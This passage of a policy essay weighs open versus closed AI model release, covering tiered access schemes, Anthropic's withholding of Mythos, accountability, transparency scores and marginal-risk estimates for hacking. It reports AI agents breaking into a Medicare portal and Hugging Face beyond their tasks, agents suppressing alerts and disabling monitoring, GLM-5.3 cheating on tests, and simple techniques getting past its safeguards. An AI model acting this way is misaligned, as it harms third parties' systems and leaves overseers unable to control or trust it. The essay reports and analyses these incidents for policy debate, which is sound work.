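The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considered Anthropic's testing proposal defensible in principle. A rich lab can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, but the exemption for less capable models is a genuine attempt to address this. The firm was more critical of the complaint about distillation, which comes from an industry that has itself faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic settled one of these lawsuits for $1.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

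Amodei's reply is more convincing for some of his proposals than for others. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and place little burden on Anthropic. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too. His opposition to a ban goes against the company's commercial interest, since a ban would have denied its American customers cheap alternatives. Others in the industry share the worry about speed. In the same week, more than 1,100 AI employees petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their companies had signed the industry letter.

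### Two tiered schemes

Test results should affect how openly a model is released, but a simple pass or fail would still class every model as either open or closed. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Testers would measure what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as an attack on a power grid. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and document the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and perhaps from intelligence agencies that hold classified data.

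Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a closed environment that does not give them the weights. If the developer could not release a model safely, it would not release it at all. The three researchers accept that this might one day leave most of the world without access to some models. They expect the rules to range from voluntary commitments to binding law, and where no law applies, the developer still decides on release.

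Toh and Jain's scheme is more specific and takes the decision away from the developer. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Anyone at the lower end; registered, identified and monitored users at the upper end | Open or gated, depending on capability |
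| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the work with the gravest consequences | Vetted organisations, with logged and revocable access | Not publicly downloadable |

The body would look at four things: the system's capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field of use (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). Each points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest of them:

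T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer cannot place a powerful model in Tier 1 by calling it educational. Training compute gives only a rough minimum for capability, and tests for dangerous abilities should largely decide between Tiers 2 and 3. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. The safety record includes whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If they don't, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

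Taking the maximum is cautious, but it can restrict models that are not very capable. Toh and Jain place any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3, which would include a modest model for the search-and-rescue drones in Brookings' example. The drones' maker would need its own copy of the model, because a hosted model is no use to a drone that has lost its connection, but it could get one only through a special agreement. Toh and Jain also concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that broad access to Tier 2 reduces this concentration without removing it.

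### How Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Leading developers now practise staged access, which differs from both schemes because the developers choose the users themselves and never hand over the weights. The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It instead shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The same skill at finding flaws would let an attacker break into these systems.

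Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that only one earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-2, had started out closed to the public in this way. OpenAI held it back in 2019 out of general caution and later published it, and it turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz argues that the danger from Mythos was concrete, since anyone with a credit card could have used it to find ways into almost all the world's software.

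Anthropic first gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to security work. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack might affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

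A week after this expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public that passes some risky requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, use the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic can offer one model on two sets of terms because it runs every copy. If it published the weights, anyone could turn Fable into something close to Mythos.

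Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access that security workers have been able to apply for since October. "Defense Access" covers tasks such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a passport or similar document, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. "Red Team Access", for organisations that stage authorised attacks, requires evidence such as professional certificates or past reports. "Specialized Access" is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

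OpenAI has a similar system. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working attack on a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. A vetted defender gets the attack code to check that a repair works, but only users of the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber can have the model run it against a live target.

### What critics said about Mythos

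The main complaint was that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who would suffer from its oversights had no say. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* raised this objection in the week after the announcement, though it acknowledged that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly. Fifty large organisations also lack the expertise to check medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software, where an attacker with specialist knowledge might succeed.

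The post also complained that outsiders could not judge the decision, because Anthropic had published impressive examples but not how often Mythos raised false alarms. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models. If those models can do much of the same work, keeping Mythos private provides less protection than it appears to. The post called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funding to give academic and civil-society researchers access.

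Selective access lets AI companies restrict dangerous abilities and still sell them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which also reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it.

Opening applications to individual researchers partly answers the criticism about expertise. It does little to reduce the concentration of power, since Anthropic still writes the criteria and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. In April, the company suggested that it might eventually be best for an independent body to run this kind of work.

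### Thresholds, testers and rivals abroad

Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable" leaves open the hardest decision, which is where to set the threshold. Companies' own thresholds are an uncertain guide. Anthropic's most prominent safety decision was to withhold Mythos, but the model's *System Card* (2026) states that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require this. Mishcon de Reya thinks that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone, and both tiered schemes give the task to public or independent bodies.

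Independent experts do not always agree either. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that current systems could not create such a weapon without considerable human expertise. But they examined different kinds of AI, and RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. Depending on which report it relied on, a regulator might have only monitored the risk or started to restrict releases.

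Companies that test their own models need to be checked too. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of missing the deadline its own policy sets for explaining the model's risks. Anthropic published such a discussion on 7 April, but acknowledged the same day that many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. Outsiders could raise the matter only because the policy was public, and they could not enforce it. Anthropic did let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model before the announcement.

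Testing can also cause harm. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. A law that requires more such tests would also need rules on how labs contain models during tests.

The greatest difficulty for testing before release is a foreign developer that publishes anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, but he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them. Toh and Jain claim only that restrictions would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. Mishcon de Reya is more skeptical and argues that keeping weights closed may delay the long-term outcome but will not change it.

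A delay can still help considerably. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and repairing them. The benefit of the delay therefore depends on how many flaws organisations repair before such models spread. In biology, a few months would help much less, because defences take years. Biology is the example that best supports Amodei's case for testing, but for this reason it is also where his case most depends on China's agreement.

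A foreign release also changes which release decisions a domestic test can justify. OpenAI published gpt-oss because it found the model no more dangerous than others already available. Under that standard, once one developer has published a dangerous model without testing it, every comparable model passes. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a moving target. A fixed limit, the alternative, would stop domestic developers from publishing models comparable to those their customers could still download from abroad.

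## The case for accountability as the basis of trust

Supporters of open release and supporters of testing disagree about who should hold a model's weights. Others argue that this matters less than whether an identifiable person or organization documents the system, lets outsiders check it and answers for the harm it causes. A patient who receives the wrong dose of medicine needs someone who can explain the error and pay compensation, and has no use for the weights. On this view, a closed company that hides its test results fails the patient in the same way as an open developer that publishes a model without describing its faults.

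### From principles to named responsibilities

This position comes more from official guidance than from the industry. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including accountability. Under the other six, people should be able to oversee an AI system, and the system should be reliable and secure, protect personal data, work in a way that others can trace and understand, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment.

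Under the accountability requirement, auditors should be able to assess a system's data, algorithms and design, developers should report its harmful effects, and people it harms should be able to seek redress. The experts added that a company need not make its trade secrets public to be auditable. A closed developer can therefore meet the requirement by giving auditors access, while an open-weight developer that kept no records of its choices would fail it.

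The experts also expected the requirements to conflict. They asked developers to identify each trade-off, record their reasons and keep the decision under review, and they wanted whoever made the decision to be accountable for it. They said a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This procedure establishes who must defend a decision to publish a model's weights, but it gives little help in making that decision. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), recent research shows that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and gains in privacy can reduce fairness, and there is still no framework for handling such trade-offs.

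NIST's risk framework turns the same idea into a management routine with four functions. "Govern" means deciding who in an organisation is responsible for AI risks and holding senior managers accountable for those risks. "Map" means describing what a system is for and whom it may affect. "Measure" means testing the system, with help from people who did not build it. "Manage" means deciding which risks to deal with first, responding to incidents and informing those affected. The framework also covers risks from outside suppliers' models and data, so a hospital that downloads an open-weight model should go through the same steps as one that rents a closed model.

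Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets up an authority to check whether the hospital did any of this. The European Union has since written some of these duties into law, with lighter documentation rules for many open models.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The objection depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. A bridge that collapses may injure the people relying on it, but it has not betrayed them. On a common philosophical account, someone deserves trust only if they have goodwill towards the person who trusts them, or recognise a moral obligation to that person. An AI system has neither, so people can only rely on it, and any trust should be placed in the people and institutions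 that build, run and oversee it.

Zanotti and colleagues (2024), in *Keep trusting!*, accept that AI systems have no goodwill but hold that they can still be trustworthy. They argue that trustworthiness need not be defined the same way for AI as for people, and that the definition for AI could combine reliability with features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

The dispute makes less difference to policy than it first appears to. If Metzinger is right, a certificate of a system's trustworthiness is really a set of claims by people: the developer claims to have tested the system, and an auditor claims to have checked the tests. A regulator should then impose duties on the developer and the auditor, and a label on the product should excuse neither. If Zanotti and colleagues are right, a regulator can sensibly certify the system itself, but somebody must still do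 the testing, and the certificate goes out of date as soon as someone fine-tunes the model. Under both views, certification therefore depends on identifiable people, although Metzinger's gives a stronger reason to object when a company blames its model.

### What comes with an open-weight model

An open-weight developer can describe a model in its model card, list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, and set legal terms in a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for all three in the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 85% stated a licence. About three-quarters had some safety-specific content, but only 21.2% had a use policy.

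The safety figures probably overstate how well the cards cover safety, because Chae and colleagues relied heavily on keyword searches. They report that 256 models' cards mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but their keywords for that category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only promotes a model's capabilities could count. The safety passages they examined often warned that a model might produce harmful content but didn't explain how anyone had tested it or when it failed. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Documentation varied more by developer, as Meta and Google wrote more about safety and Alibaba wrote less about its Qwen models.

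Use policies are also hard to enforce. About 61% of the models came under permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant such broad rights that they leave little room to forbid particular uses. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has published a separate usage policy, but the model cards do not mention it. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a company merely links to and that users never accepted. Licences rest on copyright, which may not cover model weights because it requires a human author. Even a developer with an enforceable policy usually cannot see who is breaking it.

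The more basic problem is that the original developer and the downstream developer each know only part of what an investigator would need. The original developer knows how it trained the model but not how others have changed it or where they use it, while the downstream developer knows its own changes and customers but often little about the training. Many developers train models partly on the outputs of other models without saying which, so a downstream developer may not know whether a model's refusals came from its maker's own safety work or from imitating another company's system. Fine-tuning can then weaken those refusals while the model keeps its old model card. In the Plover example, a supplier of clinic software could name every clinic that received the wrong dose without knowing that a badly scanned table had caused the error.

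Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list a model's ancestors, how its developer trained it to refuse requests, and what happened when testers attacked it. Anyone who modified the model would have to update the card. They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 that includes a use policy. The card and license would help an investigator work out who did what. They would be most useful when a company sells a product under its own name, and would do almost nothing about a criminal who downloads the model anonymously.

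### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

A company that runs its own models can keep records that an open-weight developer lacks. But those records do little to help outsiders if the company is slow to share them, as OpenAI's handling of an Australian security breach shows.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

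| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
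| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

The harm was small, since the portal held aggregate figures and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion and depended on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what had happened until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The date also caused confusion, since Albanese first said the breach had happened on 18 July.

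Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI took up to 54 to find and record the breach, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The government was largely responsible for the nine-day delay that followed, though OpenAI might have shortened it by contacting someone more senior.

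OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That may be true, and intent affects whether anyone committed a crime, which an Australian inquiry was to examine. But OpenAI still chose to give an agent with reduced safeguards access to the internet, even though no one instructed the agent to break in.

The breach supports the view that accountability can matter more than the form of release, because the agent was internal. A developer that planned to publish its weights could have had the same accident before releasing them. But the breach also supports the case for closed control, because if a stranger had run an open-weight agent against the portal, probably nobody would have emailed Australia at all.

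### California's suit against OpenAI

California is using a subpoena to seek similar information. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's office, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face and served OpenAI with the subpoena on 30 September, while continuing to monitor whether other AI companies complied with state law.

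On 16 November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", publicly available information and a few dozen redacted messages.

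OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California did not need a special AI law to sue. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The civil penalties are only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, although a court could count violations very differently. More seriously, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged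 violations, and he wants court orders that would change how it operates.

The suit may also discourage disclosure. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lab that published nothing about its agents would have given him less to use. Requiring every lab to report such incidents would remove this disadvantage, but the reports would still depend on the labs' records, which can have gaps if an agent is able to switch off its monitoring.

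### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The incidents at OpenAI are only two cases. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares companies more systematically. It scores each company's disclosures about its main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing; the model itself, including its risks and tests; and what happens after release, including use policies, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Companies can dispute their scores before publication.

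| Edition | Companies scored | Main source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven; the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend. Much of the rise in 2024 came from new information that companies released in reports the researchers had asked them to submit. For 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, raised the standard for several and added four companies, all of which scored poorly. However, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training,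 or the resulting carbon emissions. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers score higher on average than the eight closed developers, both overall and in each of the three areas. The published scores imply overall averages of about 50 and 35. But the lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, average 30, which is below the closed developers' average. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year.

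A company's business model seems to predict its score better than whether it publishes weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer is a closed developer. Perhaps corporate customers ask more questions before they buy. With only 13 companies, it is hard to separate the effect of the business model from the priorities of a few management teams, and Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

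The index measures what companies disclose, which is only the first part of accountability. A company can earn a point for describing its tests even if the tests were poor, so IBM's score of 95 does not show that its models are the safest. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually reported on their models' abilities and risks but gave too little detail for outsiders to check the results by repeating the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although a model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is.

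### What people say would raise their trust

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, is one of the largest international surveys of trust in AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, mostly in late 2024, how they used AI, whether they were willing to trust it, what benefits and risks they saw, and how they wanted governments to regulate it. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. People in emerging economies were considerably more trusting than those in advanced ones.

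About 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Most said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with assurances such as human oversight, reliability monitoring and independent checks. This fits the accountability position well, though KPMG sells checks of this kind, and few people would say in a survey that they wanted less oversight.

Such surveys record how people expect to feel about a hypothetical safeguard. They cannot show whether people would notice it or whether it works. The gap between use and trust also suggests that many people use systems they do not trust, perhaps because their employers or friends do, so stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour. A survey cannot show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because that depends on how good the systems are. Respondents might take "AI" to mean a chatbot, a medical scanner or a self-driving car,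 and few would know whether the developer had published the weights. General questions also miss specific worries, such as distrust of models from a particular country. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

### Paperwork and liability

People who worry most about dangerous models object that documentation may not make a system any safer. Chae and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing legal research from 2011 which found that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and have downsides, including for competition. They also discuss "safetywashing", in which a company publishes reassuring metrics that have little to do with real safety. They respond that privacy notices fail because ordinary consumers cannot use them, whereas model cards are for developers with technical skills.

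Their own data weaken this answer. Well-documented models do not attract more downloads, as they should if downstream developers read model cards carefully and chose models accordingly. Documents probably help more after something has gone wrong, when an investigator or a court needs to establish what a company knew. They can also make a company more careful beforehand, but only if it expects somebody with legal powers to read them.

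Supporters of open models, by contrast, worry that accountability will have too much force. Open-source licences usually disclaim warranties and limit the licensor's liability, which is part of why a volunteer or a small laboratory can afford to give its work away. If a court could hold the original developer responsible for everything that strangers later did with a model, accountability would favour the large companies whose power it is supposed to check. A large company might buy insurance or pay the damages, but a small one would be safer publishing nothing.

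A duty can have the same effect even if nobody sues. Nobel and colleagues explain that the California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to certify safety measures and meet obligations after release. A developer of an open-weight frontier model could not have met the post-release obligations, since it no longer controls the copies. The bill covered frontier models, so it would have affected small developers mainly by depriving them of models to build on.

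A narrower form of liability would hold each party responsible for what it controlled. The original developer would be responsible for its training data, its tests and any faults it concealed, a downstream developer for its changes, and a hospital for how it used the product. A small developer would not have to pay for a stranger's crimes, though it would still have to pay for records and tests. A court might also take years to decide whose change caused a particular error.

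Even well-designed liability works only if the responsible party can be found and can pay. An anonymous criminal cannot be found. No AI company could pay for harm on the scale of the engineered pandemic Amodei describes, so a promise to answer for the consequences cannot replace a decision about whether to publish the weights.

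## Whether published weights add more danger or more protection

Whether to publish a model's weights depends largely on the marginal risk of the release, which is the harm that occurs with the release minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Some harm would occur anyway, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools, older models and closed models they can misuse. The marginal risk is negative if the weights help defenders more than attackers. Nobody can observe the harm both with and without the release, so one of the two is always an estimate.

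### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations with a stake in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted the method from computer security, and an analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

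1. Identify the threat. Who would attack, with what resources, and how would they use the model? A lone hacker and an intelligence service need separate answers.
2. Estimate the existing risk. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before anyone published an image model.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risks and defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing. The analyst can also compare an open release with a closed one, but must then check how well the closed model's safeguards work.
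5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the danger, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

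They then tried the method on two kinds of misuse. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Open models could produce images of a specific person, an amateur could run the models on a laptop, and the images had already harmed victims. For automated searches for software flaws, they found a low marginal risk. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

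Their conclusion about software flaws is now out of date, partly because it relied on three stated assumptions that looked much less safe by the autumn of 2026: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The method has held up better, but few people apply it in full. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) criticises most evaluations for still not systematically comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models.

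Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose 10,000 organisations run software with serious flaws that nobody has noticed. (All figures here are invented.) A closed model becomes able to find such flaws, and its developer gives access only to vetted defenders, who repair a fixed share of the remaining systems each month. Some months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Criminals then break into 10% of the systems still unrepaired. Without the open model, they would have broken into 2% of them, using other tools or misusing the closed model.

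Let N be the number of systems, p the share that defenders repair each month, g the gap in months between the two models, a the share that criminals break into with the open model, and b the share they would have broken into anyway. The marginal risk M, counted in extra break-ins, is then

M = N(1 − p)^g × (a − b)

| Gap between the models | Extra break-ins if defenders repair 10% a month | Extra break-ins if defenders repair 25% a month |
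|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 525 | 253 |
| 7 months | 383 | 107 |
| 12 months | 226 | 25 |

Faster repair can make up for a short gap. With a gap of four months, raising the repair rate from 10% to 25% prevents almost as many break-ins as lengthening the gap to a year.

This calculation leaves out the good that the open model might do. Many organisations could not get into the closed programme, and some of them will use the open model to repair their own systems. If they repair a share r of the remaining systems before criminals reach them, the formula becomes

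M = N(1 − p)^g × (a(1 − r) − b)

With the invented figures, the release does more good than harm only if r is above 80%. If criminals would have broken into 5% of the systems anyway, rather than 2%, the threshold falls to 50%.

The gap and the speed of repair therefore determine the size of the release's effect. Whether that effect is good or bad depends on how much the weights add to what attackers could already do, and on how many defenders use them in time. Most published research measures the gap, which is much easier to measure.

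The example leaves out that programmers keep introducing new flaws, that each new closed model starts another race, and that a break-in does more damage at a power company than at a flower shop.

### The gap in hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap between open and closed models in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave both kinds of model 70 short tasks, such as finding weaknesses in websites and working out how a finished program functions. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai). It did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

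AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks. One exercise requires 32 successive steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Overall, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The network exercises had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-run company. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

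*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, also found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The model was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February how fast leading models were improving at hacking. The length of the tasks they could complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months lets closed models handle tasks about two to three times as long.

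Open models are also cheaper to run. A full run of a network exercise cost AISI about $85 with either version of Opus, and AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far in the exercise, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The gap also compares the models' capabilities without accounting for safeguards. An attacker who uses Opus may face refusals and monitoring, and may lose the account partway through an attack. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of the open models. The release of GLM-5.2 may therefore have helped attackers more than the gap in test scores suggests.

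### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, and Baptista and Chen reported the results for Reuters. The two models scored about the same on a test of finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored lower on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

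This pattern is somewhat reassuring, because a model that finds flaws better than it exploits them should favour defence. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, but attackers also need to exploit them, which defenders do only sometimes, to prove that a flaw is real or that a repair works. The advantage helps little if defenders cannot repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its programme of vetted access to Mythos, had already run into this problem by June.

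In September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

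Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants the law to require tests before release, so it had reasons to emphasise the danger. But CAISI, which sells no models, had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate tests. Cheating can raise a model's score above its actual skill, so some caution about exact scores is reasonable.

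The 64% to 100% range matters less than it appears to, because the weights are public and a determined attacker can remove the safeguards altogether. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing. Weak safeguards mainly help people who would not bother to remove them.

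If Zhipu kept to its schedule, it released the weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was earlier than Anthropic had predicted in June. GLM-5.3 also illustrates a problem with judging releases one at a time. GLM-5.2 was the leading open model for hacking in June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat it at developing attacks, according to CAISI, and GLM-5.3 took the lead soon afterwards. A regulator who compared each model only with the previous one might have found a small marginal risk each time and missed how much risk the three had added together.

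### The South Korean bank breaches

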